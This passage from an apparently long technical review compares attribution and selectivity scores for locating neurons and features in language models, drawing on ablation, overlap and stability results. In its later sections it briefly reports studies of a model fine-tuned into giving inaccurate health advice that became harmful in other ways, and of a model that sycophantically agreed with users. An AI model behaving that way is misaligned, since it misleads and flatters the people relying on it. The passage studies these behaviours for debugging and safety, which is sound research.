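Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, while zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers except the always-on ones. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. Adding back one neuron in layer 14 reduced it to 0.68, and adding another in layer 5 reduced it to 0.07. But removing the layer-14 neuron, the strongest of the six, from the full group made almost no difference, so the others can replace it. Removing both it and the layer-5 neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

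The researchers describe this as redundant voting. Part of the apparent redundancy may come from how the test measures damage. Suppose the model gives words beginning with a vowel a combined probability of 99%, and each of six neurons adds 1 to the log-odds of such a word. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 97%, for a divergence of 0.007. Removing all six lowers it to 20%, for a divergence of 1.55, more than 200 times as large. Removing one neuron has little effect in this example because the remaining support for a vowel is enough to keep the probability high, even though nothing compensates for the missing neuron.

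KL divergence is particularly insensitive to small changes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out that its first derivative is zero at the intact model, so a linear estimate of the divergence is zero whatever the true effect. For example, if a token has a 50% probability in a two-way choice, lowering it by 1 percentage point gives a divergence of 0.0002, and lowering it by 10 points gives 0.02. The first derivative of a token's log-probability is generally not zero, so a gradient score based on it can pick out neurons whose individual removal causes almost no divergence.

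Other groups are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Known neurons as a check

Shilov and colleagues checked their score on the arithmetic neurons described earlier. Their 40 highest-scoring neurons included between 60.7% (addition) and 93.3% (weekdays) of them. On average, 40 neurons picked at random from the 14,336 in the relevant layer would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons, so chance can't explain the match.

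But this score and the method that first identified the neurons both depend on output weights, so some agreement is expected. The check also didn't include a selectivity score, so it can't show whether ranking neurons by activation would have found the same ones.

### Eight scores

The comparison of eight scores is more informative. Shilov and colleagues repeated the search on one million prompts with each score, taking the top five neurons per layer, and tested the resulting groups on the same 852,263 prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the best 10,000 groups explained in at least one layer.

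| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
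| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Every score with a gradient explained at least twice as many prompts as any score without one. Activation also helped, but only when combined with the gradient. The choice of output quantity mattered much less, since the three versions of activation times gradient were within about 1.2 points of each other.

Multiplying by the size of the output weights corrects for the arbitrary scale of activations, but it raised coverage only from 2.72% to 2.74%. Knowing how much a neuron adds to the residual stream is therefore not enough. The gradient also accounts for the direction of that addition and how later layers respond to it.

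Ranking by raw activation could also fail because the same few highly active neurons are the top five in a layer on almost every prompt. Ranking by standardised activation should prevent this, because it measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron, but it did no better.

Standardised activation is the closest of the eight scores to a selectivity score. A neuron scores highly if its activation on the current prompt is many standard deviations from its average. Because the score does not contrast two sets of inputs, neurons that respond to any feature of the prompt can score highly. On a prompt about football that ends in *an*, these could be neurons that respond to football, to articles or to sentence length. A selectivity score for *an* would compare many prompts ending in *an* with similar prompts ending in *a*, so that other differences averaged out. The search for neurons that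 repeatedly appear together may remove some of this irrelevant variation, but it does not replace a controlled contrast.

The comparison also omits attribution patching, which Han and colleagues use in a form that combines a contrast with a gradient. The results therefore show that activation size is a poor way to find these groups, but they don't show how well a proper selectivity score would do.

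Activation-only scores explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups, but they may still be better than chance, because the shuffled groups also consisted of neurons with high attribution scores. The researchers made the shuffled groups by taking groups that activation times gradient had found and that explained at least one prompt, then exchanging their members within each layer. A baseline of neurons drawn at random from the whole model would probably have been easier to beat.

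Finally, the percentages describe whole groups. A score could find useful individual neurons and still do badly because those neurons didn't cluster, or because the top five included only part of a group. Belonging to a successful group also doesn't show that a neuron matters on its own, as the *an* neurons illustrate.

### Language neurons chosen in two ways

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used a true contrast. They looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using 44 sentences in each language with matching meanings. They selected neurons on 32 sentences per language and tested them on the other 12. Their main ranking used the average size of activation times the gradient of the loss. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how much their peak activation in a sentence differed between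 the languages.

After zeroing the top-ranked neurons, they measured how much the loss increased in each language. Let $Z$ be the neurons chosen for Chinese, $E$ those chosen for English, and $\Delta$ the increase in loss. The specificity of the damage is

$$S_{\text{zh}} = \Delta_{\text{zh}}(Z) - \Delta_{\text{en}}(Z), \qquad S_{\text{en}} = \Delta_{\text{en}}(E) - \Delta_{\text{zh}}(E)$$

Both values should be positive if the neurons matter mainly for their own language. The table shows how many models had a value significantly above zero.

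| Neurons removed | Chosen by activation × gradient | Chosen by activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 of 17 models | 7 of 9 |
| English | 5 of 17 | 7 of 9 |

When neurons are scored by activation times gradient, the models appear to have separable neurons for Chinese but usually not for English. In seven models, including all four Llama models, removing the "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English on average, though not significantly. When neurons are scored by activation difference, neurons specific to English appear in most models.

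Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry reverses under the second ranking. The counts don't quite support this, because seven of nine for each language is a tie. They do show that the asymmetry found with activation times gradient depends on which score is used. Both rankings support a weaker claim, that most of the models have some neurons whose removal damages one language more than the other.

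The asymmetry may arise because Chinese is easier to damage. Suppose that removing any set of important neurons raises the Chinese loss by an extra amount $f$. This adds $f$ to $S_{\text{zh}}$ and subtracts $f$ from $S_{\text{en}}$, so Chinese neurons look specific and English ones don't. The two changes cancel in the sum $S_{\text{zh}} + S_{\text{en}}$. In Llama-3.1-70B, $S_{\text{zh}}$ was 8.8 and $S_{\text{en}}$ was −4.2, for a sum of 4.6. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models under activation times gradient, so fragility alone can't account for the results.

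Activation difference did at least as well as activation times gradient for English, even though the test used zero ablation, whose effect activation times gradient estimates. This may be because activation times gradient also ranks always-on neurons highly, and these can be important for English without being specific to it. To find neurons that matter more for one language than another, attribution scores also need to be compared between languages.

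The evidence is limited by its size. Twelve test sentences per language cover very little vocabulary, and only nine models had both rankings.

### Relevance against firing rates

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared an attribution method with LAPE, the entropy score for language neurons, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Their method uses layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the model's output to each neuron. For each language, it then calculates the kurtosis of the neuron's relevance $R$ across many inputs:

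$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a neuron's relevance is usually close to its mean but occasionally far from it. The method looks for neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

The researchers zeroed equal numbers of neurons chosen by their method, by LAPE or at random. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the test in the language whose neurons were targeted.

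| Language | Relevance method | LAPE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Vietnamese | 14.9 | −1.1 | 1.2 |

Removing LAPE's neurons did less damage than removing random ones in every language, and removing its Vietnamese neurons slightly improved the Vietnamese score. This fits the earlier finding by Mondal and colleagues that language-specific neurons don't control performance on comprehension tasks. It is also compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that removing LAPE's neurons made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

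Le and Li claim that their method consistently beats the baselines, but their Chinese neurons did only about half as much damage as random ones. The method might have missed important neurons because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevance values by 1,000 doesn't change its kurtosis, so a neuron with tiny but uneven effects can outrank one with large, steady effects.

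The English result is also less specific to English than it looks, because removing the relevance method's English neurons made the model lose 24% of its original score in both English and Vietnamese. Removing the method's Vietnamese neurons had a more specific effect, with losses of 40% in Vietnamese, 23% in English and 19% in Chinese. All three tests have four options per question, so the model's original scores of 35% to 46% were not far above guessing, and small differences between the methods mean little.

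The comparison is good evidence that performance on these English and Vietnamese tests depends on neurons that attribution found and LAPE missed. The Chinese result is a reason to doubt that every attribution ranking will beat every selection by firing rate.

### Selectivity scores can disagree with themselves

A comparison between selectivity and attribution also depends on which selectivity score it uses and how carefully the researcher applies it. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons selective for concepts such as Paris, using $d'$, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of activations are, in standard deviations. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a $d'$ of about 6 on the inputs used to select them and about 2 on new inputs. For several concepts, the score on new inputs was lower than the scores the same search produced for made-up concepts.

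The researchers then held the activation of a highly selective neuron at a fixed value to see whether the model would write about the neuron's concept. This only made the text worse. They did steer the model towards the concept by adding a direction to the residual stream, computed from the average difference between sentences with and without the concept. That direction is also a kind of selectivity measure, but for thousands of coordinates at once, so the failure to steer with single neurons is no reason to dismiss selectivity altogether.

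The choice of score can determine what kind of neuron a study reports. Wu and colleagues gave the models the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for neurons whose activation depends on the number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, all the top neurons were monotonic, meaning their activation rose or fell steadily with the number. When they ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted held-out numbers, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model. These neurons respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. They made up 43% of the top 30 neurons in Llama-3.1-70B, though several Qwen models had none in the top 30.

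The first result was almost inevitable. If a neuron's activation peaks at 20.5 and falls off equally on both sides, it has no linear correlation with the numbers from 1 to 40, so the neuron gets a score of exactly zero. Scores based on means missed the middle-range neuron in a similar way.

### Information gain and ablation inside attention heads

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared a selectivity score with measured effects rather than with gradient estimates. They gave five models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. The models only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

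The researchers found between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for this task. They then ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons although they are not MLP neurons, in two ways. One ranking was based on how much zeroing a dimension lowered the log-probability of the answer's first token. The other was based on the information gain between the dimension's activation and the kind of prompt, either a question about a record or an arithmetic question with no record.

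The table shows whether the two rankings put the same dimension first and how well a simple detector could recognise questions about network records from the ablation ranking's top dimension alone. The measure of detection is AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Heads searched | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
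|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different dimension | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different dimension | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different dimension | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed exactly in only one model. That match is unlikely to be luck, because the search covered every dimension of nine heads. Agreement on the head is much weaker evidence, because the researchers searched only one head in Qwen3-8B, where the rankings had to agree, and only two in Gemma-4-E2B.

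The disagreements could have several causes besides the difference between selectivity and importance. The prompts used to calculate information gain differed in several ways, so a dimension could distinguish them by responding to arithmetic, to the presence of any record or to the wording of the question. The rankings were also based on different positions, since the researchers zeroed each dimension at every token but calculated information gain from the last token only. Finally, the comparison covered only the top dimensions, and if several dimensions separate the prompts almost perfectly, which one ranks first depends on tiny differences.

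Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of an effect without much selectivity. Its one head, taken as a whole, distinguished the prompts perfectly, but the dimension whose removal did the most damage had an AUC of 0.665, close to the average of 0.633 for a random dimension of that head. The head's information is probably spread over many dimensions.

When the researchers tried the detectors on network records from another source, mixed with trivia questions, the single-dimension detectors mostly failed, while those that used whole heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971. Even for the dimension that both rankings put first in Qwen3.5-4B, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.535. So a selectivity score and an ablation score can agree on a unit even if its response doesn't carry over to new inputs. The researchers did only one run per model, so they couldn't measure how stable the top dimensions are.

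### Contrasts between features

Other direct comparisons use sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model they had trained to give inaccurate health information, which had also become harmful in other ways. They used 35 pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts to calculate which features contributed more to the harmful answers. Their score estimates the effect of mean ablation by multiplying the gradient by the difference between a feature's activation and its average activation. They also ranked features by how much more active each was in this model than in a separate, harmless one.

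The researchers then took the top 100 features from each list and tested them by steering. They suppressed each feature in the harmful model or amplified it in the harmless one, and had another language model grade the new answers. More features from the attribution list changed the amount of harmful behaviour, and the average change was larger for that list. The same was true in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't.

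This test is fairer to selectivity than zero ablation would be. Neither score estimates the effect of amplifying a feature, and the researchers graded new answers instead of measuring the probability of the old ones. However, the two scores were also based on different comparisons. Attribution compared harmful with harmless answers from one model, whereas activation difference compared two models. Training may have changed many features unrelated to harmful answers, so ranking features by their activation difference between harmful and harmless answers might have worked better.

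*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a larger gap between the two approaches. The study selected features by the size of an activation-based coefficient, then measured the effect of steering with them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Across four settings, the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, where 50% is the rate expected by chance.

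Attribution did predict the steering effect, but this is partly a consequence of how the study measured it. The measure was a central difference, which for a feature with activation $a$ and a push of size $\delta$ is

$$\frac{F(a+\delta) - F(a-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

As $\delta$ gets smaller, this approaches the gradient, so a score built from the gradient should predict it well. The result is strong evidence against reading the coefficients as effects, but weaker evidence that attribution would predict the effects of a large intervention.

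### Tests that share an intervention with a score

The same problem affects nearly all of these comparisons. Each attribution score estimates the effect of a particular intervention, so a test that uses the same intervention is biased towards that score.

| Score | Intervention whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | Setting the activation to zero |
| (Activation − mean) × gradient | Replacing it with its mean |
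| Attribution patching | Replacing it with its value on the other input |
| Gradient alone | Pushing every neuron by the same small amount |
| Difference in activation | None |

In the earlier example with four neurons, neuron C ranks first under activation times gradient and last under attribution patching. Zeroing neurons would confirm the first-place rank, and swapping activations between the sentences would confirm the last-place rank. A researcher would have to decide what "important" means before using either test to determine which ranking is correct.

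Shilov and colleagues selected neurons with activation times gradient and tested them by zeroing activations at the same token position, which probably helped their preferred score somewhat. Gradient alone can select a neuron that is inactive on the current prompt but would have a large effect if it were active. Zeroing that neuron does nothing, so including it can't help a group pass the necessity test. This may explain part of the gap between 9.94% and 6.31%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding features that could produce an answer and attribution for finding those that did, so a steering test might favour gradient alone.

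The attribution score estimates the effect of zeroing, which the tests also use, but this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result. The score estimates one neuron's effect on one token's log-probability, while the tests zeroed groups of neurons and measured changes in the entire prediction. The researchers also used new prompts and required the groups to be sufficient as well as necessary. Gradient alone, which doesn't estimate the effect of zeroing, still explained more than twice as many prompts as any activation-only score. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) audited seven ways to select neurons and also found that attribution beat activation-based baselines, but it tested them by masking neurons, so the same concern about overlap applies.

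Some evidence suggests that attribution rankings hold up under a different type of ablation. Li and Subramani selected groups of neurons with two attribution methods and tested them with both zero and mean ablation. For a version of integrated gradients, their measure of necessity averaged 0.49 under either ablation. For RelP, it averaged 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The damage was somewhat more specific to the task under mean ablation. The experiment didn't include selectivity scores, so it can't show whether attribution would still outperform them if the ablation changed.

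Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros may not change the test much. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer to find units for grammatical agreement, and compared zero and mean ablation in seven models. In five of them, the accuracy losses from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or more, because the units' average activations were almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages were often further from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random ones, a difference of only about 2 points.

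A test can also favour selectivity scores. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested neurons by replacing their activations with their averages for another language. This most changes the neurons whose averages differ most between languages, which is what a difference in means measures. It can also activate a neuron that is normally silent, which zeroing cannot do. In that study, the most effective language neurons were those selected by both LAPE and the newer distribution-based method. It would have been useful to include an attribution score as well, to see how it performed on a test that favours selectivity scores.

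### What a neutral test would look like

No intervention is neutral, because each one favors the attribution score that estimates its effect. A fair comparison would therefore test every ranking with several interventions and give the most weight to results where the score and the intervention don't match. If swapping activations between inputs did more damage for neurons chosen by activation times gradient than for selective neurons, that would be much stronger evidence for attribution than another such result under zero ablation. If zero ablation did more damage for selective neurons, that would be strong evidence that they are important.

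*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses part of this design. In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching's estimates for attention heads correlated at 0.983 with the exact effects of replacing their activations. Replacing a head's activations is different from removing the head, so the study tested removal separately by zeroing progressively larger sets of the selected heads. It did the same with heads from another ranking. Because the study removed heads only by zeroing them, the comparison between the rankings could still depend on that choice.

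The rankings should use the same MLP neurons and minimal pairs. For subject-verb agreement, researchers could rank neurons by the difference in activation between *The keys on the cabinet* and *The key on the cabinet*, by a $t$-statistic over many such pairs, by activation times gradient, and by attribution patching. Comparing attribution patching with the activation difference alone would show how much the gradient adds. The controls should be neurons from the same layers whose activations the intervention changes by similar amounts. Otherwise, a ranking could look better only because the intervention changed its neurons' activations more.

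Selecting only the top neurons also makes it hard to see why one ranking does better, because redundancy can hide the effects of individual neurons. Researchers could instead pool the top neurons from every ranking, draw many random groups from the pool, apply each intervention to each group, and check which score best predicts the damage. No single ranking would determine the groups, and some groups would include both a neuron and its substitutes.

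The tests should also measure more than the quantity used to calculate the attribution scores. For agreement, they should use new nouns and sentence structures, and check the verbs in text the model writes freely as well as the probabilities of *is* and *are*. They should also include unrelated tasks, because otherwise a ranking could score well by picking out neurons that every task depends on.

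## Agreement between rankings and what it says about reliability

Testing every ranking with several interventions takes a lot of work, so researchers often use easier checks. They might see whether a second method picks out the same neurons, or whether the same method ranks neurons similarly on a different sample of text. These checks don't change anything inside the model, so they can't show directly that the top-ranked neurons matter.

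Agreement, stability and causal validity are different properties. Agreement is the overlap between the neurons that different methods select. Stability is how similar one method's rankings are across different samples. Causal validity is whether intervening on the selected neurons has the predicted effect. If researchers numbered a model's neurons and ranked them by number, the ranking would be perfectly stable and everyone who used it would agree, but it would contain no information about what the neurons do.

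### Overlap expected by chance

Suppose two methods each select a share $p$ of a model's $N$ neurons at random. On average, $p^2N$ neurons are in both sets and $2pN - p^2N$ are in at least one, so the expected Jaccard overlap, which divides the first number by the second, is about

$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.18 when each method selects 30% of the neurons, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. An overlap of 0.18 is therefore no better than chance for two lists that each contain 30% of the neurons, but about 350 times the chance level for two lists of 0.1%.

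Some papers report the share of each list that also appears in the other, which is larger than the Jaccard overlap. For lists of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of $J$, that share is $2J/(1+J)$, so a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of the neurons in each list are also in the other.

The formula assumes that both methods choose from the whole model. If two methods each select 1% of the neurons, all from the same 4 of 32 layers, each selects 8% of the neurons in those layers. Random choices within those layers would then give an overlap of 0.042, more than eight times the 0.005 from the formula. A better baseline uses random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the sets the methods selected.

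### Rankings based only on activations

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 residual stream coordinates in multilingual BERT. One came from Probeless, their difference-in-means score, and the other two came from probes. The linear probe ranks coordinates by the size of their weights. The Gaussian probe models activations as normally distributed and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves its predictions.

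They compared the top 100 units from each ranking. On average, two random lists of 100 would share 13 units, and three would share 1.7. In every combination of language, grammatical attribute and layer, the three rankings shared more units than three random lists would. The linear probe and Probeless usually overlapped most. Probeless also selected similar units across languages, and its lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 units.

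A probe can be accurate even when its ranking is poor. When both probes used the same ten units, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate for six of the seven rankings tested, which included random and reversed ones. Its accuracy therefore came partly from its greater ability to memorise the labels of individual words, rather than from the choice of units.

A fair comparison of the rankings requires using the same probe for each. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The Gaussian ranking was therefore good at finding a few units that encode an attribute, at least as measured by a probe.

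It was much worse at finding units that the model uses. For this test, Antverg and Belinkov tried to change one attribute of a word without changing anything else, for example turning *sleeps* into *slept*. They moved the top-ranked units from their average for the original label, $q(z)$, towards their average for another label, $q(z')$:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\bigr)$$

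The coefficient $\alpha_i$ was up to 8 for the top-ranked unit and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For grammatical number in Spanish, changing 80 last-layer units chosen by Probeless made the model produce the right word with the wrong number 40% of the time. The linear ranking reached 23% with 150 units, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. Probeless also did best in most other cases.

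This supports the distinction between encoded and used information, but the test favours Probeless because the intervention moves each unit in proportion to its difference in means, the same quantity Probeless uses to rank units. Probeless also had no clear advantage over the linear ranking in a second multilingual model, XLM-R.

Under zero ablation, hardly any of these units would have seemed to matter. For Spanish gender in an early layer, zeroing the top 50 units from Probeless caused errors on 1% of words, and none of those errors changed only the gender. Moving the same units towards the other gender caused errors on 49% of words, and 37% of all words changed only in gender.

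### Letting the methods vote

Fan and colleagues proposed evaluating rankings by how much they agree with one another. They reasoned that units selected by several methods are more likely to be informative, so a method is more trustworthy if its choices match those of the others. They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R: Probeless, intersection over union, a Gaussian probe, and three linear probes that differ only in how they penalise large weights.

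The comparison for parts of speech in BERT used each method's top 10, 30 and 50 of the 768 units in a layer. A method's average Jaccard overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 for the Gaussian probe to 0.27 for Probeless. Random lists scored 0.02, which matches the expected value for lists of these sizes.

The paper's summary gives a more favourable impression, saying that methods share over 60% of their top units, but only the closest pairs share that many. The highest overlap was 66%, between Probeless and a linear probe that combines L1 and L2 penalties. If 66% is the share of each method's list that also appears in the other's, the Jaccard overlap is about 0.49. Probeless and intersection over union, which both work directly from activations, never shared more than 30%.

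Voting works badly when the methods being compared are not independent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of any method that differs. Their own set has some of this risk, because three of the six methods are linear probes, and two of those had up to 64% of their units in common.

The Gaussian probe could also score low without being unreliable. Suppose two units have nearly identical activations and both distinguish nouns from verbs well. Probeless will rank both near the top. The Gaussian method will select one and pass over the other, because the second adds no new information. The lists differ because Probeless scores units individually, while the Gaussian method selects units that are informative together. Voting would penalize whichever method is in the minority for this difference.

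Correlated units seem to have lowered agreement between rankings. In BERT, the combined-penalty probe's overlap with the methods' joint ranking fell from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in the last layer. Fan and colleagues attribute such drops to highly correlated units in the last layer, where many different sets of units can carry the same information.

Even perfect agreement among these six methods would show only that the units encode the concept, since none of them uses the model's output.

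### Stable rankings that fail

*Faithfulness to Refusal* tested stability and causal validity on the same rankings. It ranked rows of the weight matrices in attention and MLP layers. Each row produces one number, and zeroing the row sets that number to zero. An MLP neuron in these models has a row in the gate matrix and a row in the input matrix, and zeroing either sets the neuron's activation to zero. These gate and input rows make up two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each row of the MLP's output matrix corresponds to a residual stream coordinate instead of a neuron.

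The researchers compared seven ways of ranking the rows in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three were attribution rankings:

- AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation.
- Integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero.
- A consensus ranking, which averages each row's ranks under the other two.

The other four were a random ranking, the average size of a row's weights, weight size multiplied by the size of the row's inputs, and the row's mean absolute activation. None of these compares two kinds of input, so none measures selectivity. The results are therefore evidence about ranking by magnitude, not about selectivity scores.

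The researchers measured stability by ranking the rows using 8 passages of Wikipedia text and again using 128. They measured validity by zeroing the 30% of rows ranked least important and, separately, the 30% ranked most important, then measuring perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 10.6.

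| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Overlap of the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the least important 30% | Perplexity without the most important 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights × inputs | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
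| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 | 8.32 million |

The ranking by mean activation hardly changed with sixteen times as much text, yet removing the rows it placed last raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 139,874. That is worse than giving the same probability to every token in the model's vocabulary of about 128,000. Ranking by weight size alone uses no text, so more text cannot change it, but removing the rows it placed last gave a perplexity of 1.05 million.

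Mean activation is probably stable because rows differ greatly in typical scale. If one row usually produces values around 5 and another around 0.05, a few sentences are enough to rank them correctly. More text makes the averages more precise without making them a better measure of importance.

A ranking that changes completely with each sample can't be reliable, so stability is useful for ruling out rankings that are mostly noise. Of the two basic attribution methods, integrated gradients was more stable than relevance propagation and much better at identifying rows that the model can do without. However, a stable ranking still has to pass a causal test.

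The stability figures also somewhat overstate stability, because the 8 passages were among the 128. In a harder test, the researchers used general web text instead of Wikipedia. The lowest 30% under relevance propagation then had an overlap of 0.65 with the original list, and perplexity changed from 830 to 732. The list from integrated gradients changed less, with an overlap of 0.77, but perplexity changed more, from 98 to 206.

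### How strong the attribution results are

The large gap between attribution and magnitude appeared in all five models. Removing the lowest 30% by any attribution ranking gave perplexities between 66 and 993, while the other rankings gave between 48,000 and more than 3 billion.

But removing 30% of rows badly damaged LLaMA-3.1-8B even with the better rankings. Its average accuracy on eight standard tasks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients and to 29% with relevance propagation. Relevance propagation was thus no better than removing random rows, which left accuracy at 32%. At lower removal rates, ranking by magnitude can do better than integrated gradients. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the same share by integrated gradients raised it to 57. Some of Gemma's rows may produce almost nothing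 on ordinary text, in which case a low mean activation would correctly identify them as removable.

The researchers summarise validity as the perplexity after removing the most important rows minus the perplexity after removing the least important ones. This can be misleading, since both perplexities can be far above the level at which the model stops working. The difference in average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, is more informative. Mean activation has a large perplexity difference, 790,875, but its loss difference is only 1.9, compared with 9.2 for relevance propagation and 9.6 for integrated gradients.

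A control experiment complicates the result for relevance propagation. The researchers removed rows at random, but took the same number from each layer as each attribution method had. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, random removal gave a perplexity of 1,301, much worse than the method's 97.8. But with the counts from relevance propagation, random removal gave 459, better than the method's 830. Random removal also beat relevance propagation in Qwen3-8B, with a perplexity of 649 compared with 724.

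In this test, relevance propagation chose suitable layers, but the rows it chose within them were no better than random ones. Integrated gradients chose both suitable layers and useful rows. Mean activation might also have failed partly because of where it removes rows. It compares raw activations across attention and MLP matrices at every depth, and the typical size of activations may differ between these matrices. Ranking rows separately within each matrix would test more fairly whether activation identifies the important ones.

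### Agreement among the seven rankings

When each method selected 30% of the rows, the average overlap between the attribution rankings was 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the model and the type of layer. This overstates how well independent methods agree, because one of the three rankings is an average of the other two. The overlap between relevance propagation and integrated gradients alone was 0.49 to 0.55, still well above the chance level of 0.18. At that overlap, the two lists shared roughly two thirds to 70% of their rows.

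In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two magnitude rankings that use text, mean activation and weights × inputs, agreed more closely than this, with an overlap of 0.91 in attention layers and 0.70 in MLP layers. Combining the rankings by vote could therefore have favored two methods that both fail the causal test.

Agreement between the two attribution methods was more useful. The researchers removed only the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30%, which is about a fifth of all rows, judging by the overlap between the lists. Perplexity was 10.7, almost the same as in the intact model. Removing the lowest 20% by the consensus ranking gave a perplexity of 30.0, so requiring both methods to agree seems to have prevented the removal of some important rows.

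The researchers also removed the rows that only relevance propagation had placed in its lowest 30%, which gave a perplexity of 28.0. Removing the lowest 30% by consensus gave 66.1, and they suggest from this comparison that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal. But the exclusive set contains only about 10% of the rows, again judging by the overlap. Removing the lowest 10% by consensus gave 16.2, so at about the same size, the rows on which the methods disagree were worse choices for removal.

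### Adding refusal by removing rows

A ranking can identify rows that matter for language in general but miss those behind a particular behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* therefore also tested whether removing selected rows makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. It used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in five categories: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal.

For each request, they calculated how strongly the model favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer. They used attribution to find rows that push towards answering, and ranked these rows within each layer on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score was

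$$S_i = \bigl(r_i^{\text{harmful}} - r_i^{\text{harmless}}\bigr) - \lambda\, r_i^{\text{general}}$$

where the last term is the row's rank for predicting ordinary text and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the score protects general ability. For example, a row with ranks of 0.95 on harmful requests, 0.40 on harmless ones and 0.30 on ordinary text gets a score of 0.40 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. The comparison between harmful and harmless requests removes rows that help the model answer any request.

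In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the unedited model refused 49% of the hateful requests. Removing the rows chosen by relevance propagation raised this to 82%, and removing those chosen by integrated gradients raised it to 84%. Both edited models refused fewer than 2% of the matched harmless requests. Removing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered refusal of hateful requests to 12%. That ranking again involved no contrast, so the experiment can't show how well ranking rows by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless requests would have worked.

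For relevance propagation in this model, the researchers also removed random rows, taking the same number from each layer. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models refused in this comparison.

| Category | Rows removed | Chosen rows | Random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
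| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

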